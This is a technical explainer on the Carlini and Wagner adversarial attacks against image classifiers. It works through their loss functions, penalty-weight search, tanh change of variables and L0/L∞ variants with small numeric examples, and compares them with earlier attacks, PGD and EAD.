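# Carlini and Wagner attacks on neural networks and what they reveal about the networks

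## Adversarial examples and the attacks that came before

The Carlini and Wagner attacks are three algorithms that search for the smallest change to an input that makes a neural network misclassify it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built them mainly to measure how robust networks are. If a tiny change to a photograph changes a network's answer from "cat" to "truck", the network is fragile at that photograph. Researchers can compare the size of the smallest such change across networks, training methods and defences.

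An input changed in this way is an adversarial example, and the change is the perturbation, written δ. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and demonstrated them in deep networks. They altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, but AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the altered photographs as ostriches. Random noise has no comparable effect. A network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hard to read, but perturbations computed for that network, about sixteen times weaker than the noise, made it misclassify every digit.

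### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input x and returns one of a fixed list of classes. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so x is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each pixel. The network passes these numbers through its layers and ends with one score per class. The scores are the logits, Z(x). A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

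F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and that class is the network's answer.

The logit margin is the difference between the logits of two competing classes, which is 1 for the top two classes in this example. This margin changes as the pixels change. The decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible images, where the top two logits tie and the answer switches from one class to the other. The input margin is the distance from x to the nearest point on that surface. A large logit margin does not guarantee a large input margin, because if the logits change steeply as the pixels change, a small change to the image can reduce a large logit margin to zero.

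An attack needs the gradient with respect to the input to find such a step. For each pixel, this gradient gives the rate at which some output of the network changes as the pixel brightens. Backpropagation computes it, just as it computes the gradients used to adjust the network's weights in training, but an attack adjusts the image and leaves the weights fixed. The output is often the cross-entropy loss J(x, y), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to class y. An attack can therefore make the true class less probable by raising its loss, or make another class more probable by lowering the loss for that class.

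### The size of a change

Which change is "smallest" depends on the distance measure. Four measures are in common use, and a four-pixel image is enough to show how they differ.

| Distance | What it measures | δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | δ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels altered | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | total change | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

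The two perturbations are the same size in L2, but the first is smaller in L0 and L1, and the second is smaller in L∞. An attack that minimises L0 therefore tends to produce a few conspicuous specks, while one that minimises L∞ tends to produce a faint change over the whole picture. Carlini and Wagner wrote one attack each for L0, L2 and L∞ because earlier work had used those three. They thought none of the three perfectly matches human judgements of similarity, and they declined to say which comes closest.

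### What an attack searches for, and what it needs to know

A targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. The targeted task is harder, and how much harder depends on the target. Turning a 4 into a 9, for example, takes a smaller change to the image than turning it into a 0. Carlini and Wagner therefore reported results for each attack on the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one picked at random.

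Attacks also differ in what they hold fixed. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, divide them into two families. A minimum-norm attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the network misclassifies x + δ,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen distance. A fixed-budget attack starts from a permitted size ε and solves

maximise the loss at x + δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In both cases x + δ must remain a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. The Carlini and Wagner attacks are minimum-norm attacks. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out that these attacks give more information than fixed-budget attacks, because the distances they find for each image can be used to calculate the network's accuracy at any budget. If an attack fools a network on three images at distances 0.5, 1.2 and 2.0, the network's accuracy under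 that attack is two out of three at a budget of 1 and one out of three at a budget of 1.5. A fixed-budget attack would need a separate run for each budget.

All the attacks in this section assume full, or white-box, access to the model. The attacker has the architecture and every weight, and can therefore compute any gradient. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) rank weaker levels of access in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. An attacker might have only similar training data, only the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, or only a collection of past inputs and outputs.

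Weaker attackers can still succeed because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST by testing examples made for each of six models on the other five. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors on a network with two layers of 100 units, although stronger random noise caused none. Examples made for the smaller network caused only 6.6% errors on the larger one, and error rates across all pairs ranged from 2% to 87.1%. Examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so they are unlikely to be quirks of a single training run.

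### The earlier attacks

**L-BFGS.** The original attack came with the original discovery. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the closest image to x that the network assigns to a chosen class t. The condition "the network answers t" is awkward for an optimiser, since the answer jumps from one class to another with nothing in between, so they replaced it with a loss:

minimise c‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t), with x + δ in [0, 1]ⁿ.

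L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, solves this problem for a given c, and an outer search tries different values of c to find the closest image that still gets the label t. A larger c favours smaller perturbations because c multiplies the size of the change. (Carlini and Wagner later multiplied the other term by c instead, which reverses its meaning.) The procedure would find the exact minimum for a convex loss, one with a single valley, but neural network losses are not convex, so it finds only an approximation. It is also slow because each image requires a series of optimisations.

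**Fast gradient sign.** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut the cost to a single gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Every pixel moves by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss for the true class y. The targeted version instead subtracts the corresponding term for the target class. The method grew out of an argument about why adversarial examples exist. If a score is purely linear, w·x, then shifting each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average absolute weight. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and a shift of 0.05, the score rises by about 3.9, although no pixel moves by more than a twentieth of its range. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ordinary networks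 behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

The fast gradient sign method is exact for a linear two-class model, where no other perturbation within the L∞ budget increases the loss more. For a deep network, it only estimates the best perturbation from the gradient at the original input. Researchers designed it to generate thousands of adversarial examples quickly during training, and Carlini and Wagner note that it was not designed to find minimal changes.

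**Iterative gradient sign.** An obvious repair is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this:

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

If a pixel has changed by more than ε from its original value, the clipping step sets it to the nearest value within the permitted range. The step size α was one brightness level out of 255. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the iterative method produced finer perturbations and confused the classifier more often at moderate ε, whereas the one-step method obscured the picture with noise at large ε.

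**JSMA.** Papernot and colleagues went after a different quantity, the number of pixels altered. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack takes its name from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel. For a pair of pixels p and q and a target class t, it computes

α = the sum over p and q of ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ

β = the sum over p and q of Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ

and picks the pair with the largest value of −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0. Brightening such a pair raises the target's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes. The attack changes both pixels, recomputes the table and repeats until the answer is t or the number of altered pixels hits a cap.

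The attack selects pixels in pairs because single pixels rarely pass the test. A pixel with derivatives of 4 for the target class and 0.2 for the other classes combined fails because the second number must be negative. Paired with a pixel whose derivatives are −0.5 and −3, it gives totals of 3.5 and −2.8, so the pair passes. On MNIST, the attack changed about 4% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. It chooses pairs greedily and does not recheck whether earlier ones were necessary.

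**DeepFool.** The authors of the fourth approach said outright that they were building a measuring tool. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a case that has an exact answer. If a two-class classifier is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, its boundary is a flat surface and the shortest way there is a straight line at right angles to it:

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

With w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 1, δ is (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.2. A real network is not linear, so DeepFool replaces it with its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the predicted class changes. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to each competing class's approximate boundary and steps toward the nearest, which makes the attack untargeted. Finally, it lengthens the perturbation by 2% to push the image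 across the boundary. It usually needed fewer than three rounds. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues claimed only a good approximation.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, appeared a year after Carlini and Wagner's attacks, but it is included here because so much later evidence depends on it. It is essentially the iterative gradient sign method, usually started from a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but at very similar values of the loss. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that there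 might be isolated points with much higher loss that such attacks would not find.

They wanted a strong attack in order to train against it. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over the weights θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples it finds. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with fast gradient sign, and the network's error on examples from the same kind of attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on fast gradient sign examples with large budgets and then attacked them with PGD, they found no robustness, because the networks had learned to handle only one narrow family of perturbations.

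### Why a weak attack makes a fragile network look robust

An adversarial example at distance 2 proves that the decision boundary is no more than 2 away. It does not rule out another at distance 0.1 that the attack missed. So for any attack, however good,

distance found ≥ input margin,

and the attack supplies an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a proof that no image within some radius changes the answer. Carlini and Wagner judged such proofs much harder to obtain in practice, and all attempts up to then had needed approximations. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, later used formal verification to construct examples that are provably the closest possible.

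Without a lower bound, nobody can tell how loose the upper bound is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran three attacks on the same networks and showed how loose it could be. The networks included classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The figures are average L2 perturbations as a fraction of the image's L2 length.

| Network | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS | DeepFool |
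|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| LeNet on CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Network in Network on CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 0.023 |

Someone who used only the fast gradient sign method would conclude that fooling the MNIST network takes a perturbation as large as the image. The comparison is partly unfair, because the method works in L∞ and the perturbations here are measured in L2. In L∞, the gap for the same network shrinks from fivefold to 2.6-fold, which is still a large error in estimating the perturbation needed.

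Measuring robustness with a weak attack can also give the wrong direction for a change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the Network in Network classifier extra training on fast gradient sign examples and tracked its robustness with both fast gradient sign and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign measurements exaggerated the benefit and did not show a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data, while the DeepFool measurements did.

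Fixed-budget attacks have a similar problem, because a network's accuracy under one attack is only an upper bound on its accuracy under the best possible attack. One of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks kept 56.1% accuracy under fast gradient sign but 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD with the same perturbation budget. On MNIST, their network's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% as they gave PGD more steps and restarts. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind RobustBench, a widely used ranking of robust models. They argue that a high score may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the ranking can't distinguish between them.

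In 2016 the most promising defense against adversarial examples was defensive distillation, a retraining method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Either distillation had moved the decision boundary away from the images, or the boundary was still close and the attacks were failing to find it. Carlini and Wagner needed a stronger attack to determine which was true.

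## How the Carlini and Wagner attacks work

Carlini and Wagner started from the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed three years earlier. Given an image x and a wrong class t, they wanted the smallest perturbation that makes the network answer t:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the network answers t at x + δ, with x + δ in [0, 1]ⁿ.

Gradient descent cannot solve this problem directly, because the network's predicted class changes in jumps. The pixel limits also cause difficulty, because an ordinary gradient step can move a pixel below 0 or above 1. The L2 attack rewrites both conditions so that a standard optimiser can handle them. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, and the L∞ attack keeps most of the L2 attack's method but replaces the distance term.

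### The loss function

To deal with the jumps, the attack uses a function f that is positive while the network gives some other answer and falls to zero when the target class draws level. It adds this function to the squared distance:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The penalty weight c sets how heavily a failure to reach the target class counts against a larger perturbation. The function itself is

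f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. The outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ. The confidence parameter κ is normally 0, so f equals this difference while another class has a higher logit than the target, and 0 once the target's logit is the highest.

An untargeted attack reverses the margin, subtracting the largest other logit from the logit of the original class s, again with a floor at −κ. Carlini and Wagner regarded this as requiring less computation but often being less accurate than attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result.

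They chose this f after comparing seven candidates, some of which used softmax probabilities instead of logits. Carlini's released code, *nn robust attacks* (2016), therefore requires a model without its softmax layer. The L0 program, Carlini's *l0_attack.py* (2016), stops with an error if the model's scores lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, since they are then almost certainly probabilities.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains the advantage of f over the cross-entropy loss used in the L-BFGS attack. Once the target class has the highest score, f is constant, so the search only reduces the distance to the original image. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the target's probability approaches one, so minimizing it moves the image further from the original than necessary.

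### A two-pixel example

Take an image with two pixels, both at 0.5. The original class leads the target by a logit margin of 1, and the gradient of that margin is (3, 4). Suppose also that the network is exactly linear in this region, so that

margin = 1 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂.

Darkening either pixel reduces the margin, and darkening the second reduces it faster. This example uses the same numbers as the DeepFool example, so the smallest L2 change is again (−0.12, −0.16), a step of length 0.2 directly against the gradient. Any step of length d in that direction lowers the margin by 5d, because the gradient has length 5.

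The attack doesn't know this answer and has to find it by minimising distance plus penalty. Along the same direction, with κ = 0, the quantity to minimise is

d² + c(1 − 5d) for d up to 0.2, and d² beyond that.

Setting the derivative of the first expression to zero gives d = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the minimum is at d = 0.1, where the perturbation has closed only half the margin and the network's answer hasn't changed. For the minimum to reach the decision boundary at d = 0.2, c must be at least 0.08. Raising c further doesn't move the minimum, because past the boundary f is zero and only the d² term is left.

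If these are the only two classes, cross-entropy makes the penalty c · log(1 + exp(1 − 5d)), and the minimum falls exactly on the boundary only at c = 0.16. At c = 1, the minimum is at a distance of about 0.485, more than twice as far as necessary, whereas the margin loss still gives 0.2.

Squaring the distance lets even a small c start the search moving, because the squared distance has zero slope at the original image. With plain distance, the search would minimise d + c(1 − 5d), which is a straight line, so the best choice would be not to move at all for any c below 0.2 and to go all the way to the boundary for any c above 0.2.

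### Choosing the penalty weight

A huge value of c would do no harm in the example, but it can on a real network, because the logits are nonlinear functions of the pixels. With a large c, the first steps move in the direction that reduces f fastest, and the distance has almost no effect on them. The search can then settle in a poor local minimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that produces a misclassification.

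No single value of c works in every case. Multiplying all the logits in the example by 10 would leave the network's classifications unchanged but lower the smallest workable c from 0.08 to 0.008. The attack has to search for c separately for each image and target.

Carlini's *l2_attack.py* (2016) begins at c = 0.001 and multiplies by 10 after each failure. After the first success it halves the interval between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. By default it tries nine values. On the two-pixel image, if the optimiser finds the exact minimum every time and a tie counts as a success, the search goes like this:

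| Try | c | Distance | Margin left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.988 | failure |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.875 | failure |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | success |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.313 | failure |
| 5 | 0.0775 | 0.194 | 0.031 | failure |
| 6 | 0.0888 | 0.2 | 0 | success |
| 7 | 0.0831 | 0.2 | 0 | success |
| 8 | 0.0803 | 0.2 | 0 | success |
| 9 | 0.0789 | 0.197 | 0.014 | failure |

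The last six tries do not reduce the distance, because the example has a single minimum and the third try already found it. On a curved loss, each new c can lead the optimiser to a different image, and the program keeps the closest adversarial example from all the tries.

### Keeping the pixels valid

L-BFGS has a version that accepts limits on each variable, but most optimisers do not. Carlini and Wagner considered three ways round this.

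One way to keep pixels between 0 and 1 is to take an ordinary gradient descent step and then set any pixel outside that range to the nearest limit. Carlini and Wagner call this projected gradient descent, but the PGD attack also limits the size of the perturbation. The method can work badly with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because clipping changes the image without updating the momentum.

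Another approach is to let the variables go out of range and clip them only when they are passed to the network. This leaves the optimiser's internal state intact but creates regions where the gradient from the network is zero. If a variable has reached 1.3, for example, the network receives 1, and a small change to the variable doesn't change the logits. The network's gradient therefore can't guide the optimiser to lower the variable, even when a darker pixel would help.

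The attack uses a change of variables instead. It gives each pixel a new variable w, which can be any real number, and sets

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. For instance, w = 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, and w = −3 gives 0.0025. In the example, the search starts at w = (0, 0) and ends near (−0.245, −0.332), where the pixels are 0.38 and 0.34. The distance term still measures the change in the pixels, so the best image is the same as before.

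The curve flattens towards its ends. For a pixel with brightness p, the slope is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but about 0.02 at a brightness of 0.99. A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so Carlini's code first shifts the whole image very slightly towards grey. The shift matters for MNIST, where most of the background is completely black.

### The optimiser, the starting points and the rounding

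For each value of c, the attack minimises the objective over w with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each variable's gradient and of the gradient's square, and it divides the first average by the square root of the second to set the step. The step size therefore depends little on the gradient's overall scale, which is useful here because c and the slope of the tanh curve both rescale the gradient by large factors. Carlini and Wagner found equally good adversarial examples with plain gradient descent, but it took much longer than Adam.

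Any such search can end in a local minimum. The paper's remedy is to run the search from several random starting points, drawn uniformly from a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from the original image to the closest adversarial example found so far. Carlini's *l2_attack.py* omits this step and, for each new c, resets Adam and starts again from the original image.

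The last problem is that image files don't store arbitrary brightness values. Each pixel has one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255, and the optimiser ignores this until the end. In the example, the pixels 0.38 and 0.34 correspond to levels 96.9 and 86.7, which round to 97 and 87. The rounded image has a margin of +0.006, so the rounding has pushed it back over the boundary and the network gives its original answer again. (The starting value of 0.5 lies between two levels itself, but that does not affect the point.)

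Carlini and Wagner repair such cases with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. Lowering the first pixel by one more level, to 96, brings the margin to −0.006 and the distance to 0.201. This repair never failed in their experiments. Earlier work had mostly ignored rounding, which was reasonable because a fast gradient sign perturbation of 0.1 moves each pixel by about 25 levels. But the L2 attack's perturbations are so small that rounding can undo them.

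### The L2 attack as an algorithm

Put together, the attack on an image x with target class t runs as follows.

1. Convert each pixel of x to its w value, and set c to 0.001 and κ to 0.
2. Compute the image ½(tanh(w) + 1) and pass it through the network to get the logits.
3. Compute the squared distance to x plus c · f, and find its gradient with respect to w by backpropagation.
4. If the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ, and the image is closer to x than any earlier success, save it.
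5. Update w with Adam, and repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 10,000 times.
6. If any image in the run succeeded, try a smaller c. Otherwise try a larger one. Return w to its starting value and go back to step 2, until the search has tried nine values of c.
7. Optionally, repeat the search from random points near x.
8. Round the closest saved image to whole brightness levels, and if it no longer gets the label t, adjust single pixels until it does.

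At these settings, attacking one image with one target can require running the network forwards and backwards 90,000 times, compared with once for the fast gradient sign method. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives this as the reason the attack is impractical for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples throughout.

Other implementations use less computation. Baidu (2019) included the attack in a robustness benchmark, where by default it tries five values of c with 1,000 steps for each, an eighteenth of the computation. Results reported for "the C&W attack" can therefore come from searches of very different strength, so the settings should be reported with any distance that the attack produces.

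### What the confidence parameter does

With κ = 0, f stops falling at the boundary, where the target class is only just ahead. With a positive κ, f keeps falling until the target leads by κ. In the example, κ = 1 means that the perturbation must lower the margin from +1 to −1 instead of 0. This doubles the L2 distance from 0.2 to 0.4 and the smallest workable c from 0.08 to 0.16. If these are the only two classes, the target's final probability is about 0.73 instead of 0.5.

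κ should be 0 when measuring the input margin, because larger values add distance. Carlini and Wagner introduced larger values to make strongly misclassified examples, which transfer better to other models.

The parameter κ is measured in logits, and their scale is partly an accident of training. If all the logits in the example were ten times larger, the margin would start at 10 and fall by 50 per unit of distance. With κ = 1, the required distance would then be 11/50 = 0.22 instead of 0.4, even though the two networks classify every image identically. The same κ can therefore require very different perturbations for different networks.

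### The L0 attack

The best perturbation of the two-pixel image depends on the distance:

| Distance | Smallest perturbation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | (0, −0.25) | 1 pixel |
| L1 | (0, −0.25) | 0.25 |
| L2 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.2 |
| L∞ | (−1/7, −1/7) | 1/7, about 0.143 |

For L0, changing one pixel is enough. Darkening the second pixel by 0.25 removes the margin, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. Darkening only the first pixel would also work, but it would have to change by 1/3.

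Gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly. L0 counts the altered pixels, and a pixel counts the same whether it changes by 0.3 or by 0.001, so the count is flat except for a jump at zero. Carlini and Wagner use a process of elimination. They first let the L2 attack change every pixel. If it succeeds, they freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value and run the L2 attack again on the rest. They repeat this until the L2 attack fails, then use the result of the last successful run.

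To estimate a pixel's contribution, Carlini and Wagner multiply the pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel. The size of the change alone is a poorer guide, because a large change may barely affect the logits. In the example, the L2 attack returns (−0.12, −0.16), and the products have magnitudes 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 and 4 × 0.16 = 0.64. The L0 attack freezes the first pixel because its product is smaller. The next L2 run can change only the second pixel, and it returns (0, −0.25). Freezing that pixel too would leave nothing to change, so the L0 attack stops with one altered pixel.

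The formula in the paper contains an error. It freezes the pixel with the smallest value of gᵢ · δᵢ, where g is the gradient. A useful change lowers f, which makes the product negative, so the smallest value belongs to the most useful pixel. Here the products are −0.36 and −0.64, so the formula would freeze the second pixel, the more useful one. Carlini's program uses the absolute values of both factors, which gives the intended order.

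The program also saves time by freezing several pixels per round. It starts with the least important pixel and works up, stopping at the first pixel whose product exceeds 0.01, or when it has frozen about 0.3 times the square root of the number of pixels that the current perturbation changes. If the perturbation changes 400 pixels, for example, the program can freeze up to six per round.

Two more details speed up the repeated searches. Each run starts from the previous solution, called a warm start, because the best perturbation with one more frozen pixel is usually close to the last one. Instead of using binary search to find c, the attack starts with a very low value, doubles it after every failure, and stops above a fixed limit. These changes make the L0 attack about as fast as the L2 attack with a single starting point on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though it is much slower on ImageNet.

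JSMA starts with no altered pixels and adds them, whereas the Carlini and Wagner attack starts with all pixels and removes those it doesn't need, re-optimising the remaining values each time. It is still greedy, because it never restores a pixel it has removed. The final set is minimal in the sense that the search could not shrink it further, but a different, smaller set may exist.

### The L∞ attack

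L∞ distance has a gradient, but a nearly useless one. The obvious objective would be

minimise c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞

and its second term depends only on the largest change. Suppose that one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The distance term pushes the first pixel back and puts no pressure on the second, while f may push both outwards. After one step the changes might be 0.48 and 0.51. Now the second pixel is the largest, and the next step reverses their roles. The search goes back and forth between the two without bringing both down, and an image with hundreds of pixels near the maximum makes this worse, because only one of them shrinks at a time.

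Carlini and Wagner solve this with a threshold τ and a penalty on every change that exceeds it:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

All the large changes now shrink together, while changes below τ add no penalty. The threshold starts at 1, where it has no effect. Whenever the search finds an adversarial example with all its changes below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current image. It stops when the search can't find such an example. It chooses c by doubling, as in the L0 attack.

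The paper omits the absolute value from the penalty. As printed, the penalty would apply only to pixels that get brighter, so it would have no effect in the two-pixel example, where both get darker. A later re-implementation, *attack_cw.py*, includes the absolute value. It also saves rounds by lowering τ to the largest change found before multiplying by 0.9, and it stops once τ falls to 1/256, roughly one brightness level.

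With that version, the example takes only a few rounds. Suppose the first search, which has no penalty, follows the gradient to (−0.12, −0.16). The largest change is 0.16, so the next threshold is 0.144. The second pixel's change exceeds this threshold, so the search reduces it to 0.144 and increases the first pixel's change to about 0.141 to compensate. The search cannot meet the next threshold, about 0.13, because darkening both pixels by 0.13 lowers the margin by only 7 × 0.13 = 0.91. The attack returns a distance of about 0.144, close to the true minimum of 1/7.

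The factor of 0.9 limits the attack's precision. Even if each inner search were perfect, the attack could stop up to 11% above the true minimum, because it never tests thresholds between the last successful threshold and 0.9 times that value. A factor closer to 1 would narrow the gap but require more rounds.

Baidu's L∞ version of the attack has the same name but lacks this fix. It penalises only the largest change, the approach Carlini and Wagner rejected. Its gradient also omits the sign of that change, so when the largest change is a darkening, the distance term darkens the pixel further. Distances from this program are likely to overstate a network's robustness.

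### EAD, a variant that mixes L1 and L2

Carlini and Wagner wrote no attack for L1, the total change. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, filled the gap by adding one term to the L2 attack:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks are named after the elastic net, which is what statisticians call a mixture of L1 and squared L2 penalties. The loss f is the same as before, and with β = 0 the objective matches that of the L2 attack.

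The L1 term favours sparse perturbations. The squared penalty on a tiny change is almost zero, so the L2 attack spreads small changes over many pixels. The L1 penalty grows at the same rate however small the change is, so the attack drops changes that contribute little. In the two-pixel example, β = 1 moves the best perturbation from (−0.12, −0.16) to (−0.04, −0.22). Its L1 size falls from 0.28 to 0.26 and its L2 size rises from 0.2 to 0.224. At β = 1.5 the best perturbation is (0, −0.25), which leaves the first pixel unchanged.

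The tanh trick fails for this objective. The L1 penalty has a sharp corner at zero change, and ordinary gradient steps tend to jump across the corner instead of stopping on it. Chen and colleagues therefore work with the pixels directly and use an iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Each round takes a gradient step on the L2 attack's objective and then adjusts every pixel:

- if the pixel differs from its original value by β or less, it returns to the original value;
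- if it differs by more, the change shrinks by β, and the result stops at 0 or 1 if it would leave the valid range.

With β = 0.01, a change of −0.004 becomes 0 and a change of −0.20 becomes −0.19. The shrinking step can set changes to exactly zero, which gradient steps alone almost never do. It also keeps pixel values within their limits, so the attack doesn't need tanh. A momentum term speeds up the search.

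Chen and colleagues compared the two ways of solving the problem on 1,000 MNIST digits with random target classes. Both succeeded on every digit in the runs below. The figures are average perturbation sizes.

| β | L1 with tanh | L1 with shrinkage | L2 with shrinkage | L∞ with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.46 | 22.63 | 1.953 | 0.512 |
| 0.001 | 22.42 | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 |
| 0.01 | 22.27 | 13.56 | 2.395 | 0.852 |

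Raising β had practically no effect with tanh, but with shrinkage it cut the total change by 40% while making the remaining changes larger. Chen and colleagues chose β = 0.001, which made the L1 size 23% lower than at β = 0 and the L2 size only 2% higher.

They also tried two rules for choosing the final image from all the successes in a run, taking either the smallest elastic-net penalty or the smallest L1 size. The L1 rule reduced the L1 size further but also increased the L2 size further. On ImageNet photographs, it gave an average L1 size of 40.9 and an average L2 size of 1.598, compared with 232.2 and 0.705 for the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack. Both attacks always succeeded. A network can therefore have adversarial examples that seem far from the original image in L2 but are very close in L1, so measuring robustness in one distance reveals little about robustness in the other.

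There is also modest evidence that the Carlini and Wagner attack and EAD find different enough examples to be useful together. Chen and colleagues added 9,000 adversarial examples from one or both attacks to the MNIST training set, retrained the network and attacked it again. The average L2 distance that the Carlini and Wagner attack needed rose from 1.972 to about 2.47 with either set of examples, and to 2.513 with both. Its average L1 distance rose from 22.46 to 24.97 after training on its own examples, to 26.11 after training on EAD's, and to 27.32 after training on both. EAD's average L1 distance was no higher after training on both sets (16.83) than after training on EAD's examples alone (17.04). Both attacks still succeeded every time against the retrained networks.

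## Experiments on the parts: which design choices matter

The L2 attack differs from L-BFGS in its loss function, its optimiser and how it keeps pixels between 0 and 1. Any one of these changes might explain its success, so Carlini and Wagner tested the parts separately. Their main experiment paired each of seven loss functions with each of three ways of keeping pixels in range. They ran each of the 21 combinations on 1,000 random MNIST instances, trying 20 values of c and taking 10,000 Adam steps for each value.

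### The seven losses

Three of the losses use the softmax probabilities directly, two use logarithms of probabilities, and two use logits. The table gives the results for random target classes with the tanh change of variables. "Smoothed" means the loss replaces max(m, 0) with log(1 + exp(m)), which has no corner at zero.

| Loss | What the attack minimises | Average L2 distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
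| f1 | cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | highest other probability minus the target's, floored at 0 | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | smoothed version of f2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | 0.5 minus the target's probability, floored at 0 | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | a logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | highest other logit minus the target's, floored at 0 | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 | smoothed version of f6 | 3.53 | 100% |

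The L2 attack uses f6, with the confidence parameter κ added. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its perturbations were about 25% larger. All the failures came from losses on raw probabilities.

The low average for f2 is misleading, because it leaves out the 56% of instances on which the attack failed. The problem is worse for the hardest target classes, where f2 averaged a distance of 2.93 but succeeded only 18% of the time. The logit loss f6 averaged 6.03 on those targets and never failed.

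Carlini and Wagner found the same ranking of losses on CIFAR-10 but reported only the MNIST figures. The ratios between the distances are more useful than the distances themselves, because the paper also reports an average of 1.76 for the finished L2 attack on MNIST, about half the 3.47 in this experiment, and does not explain the difference.

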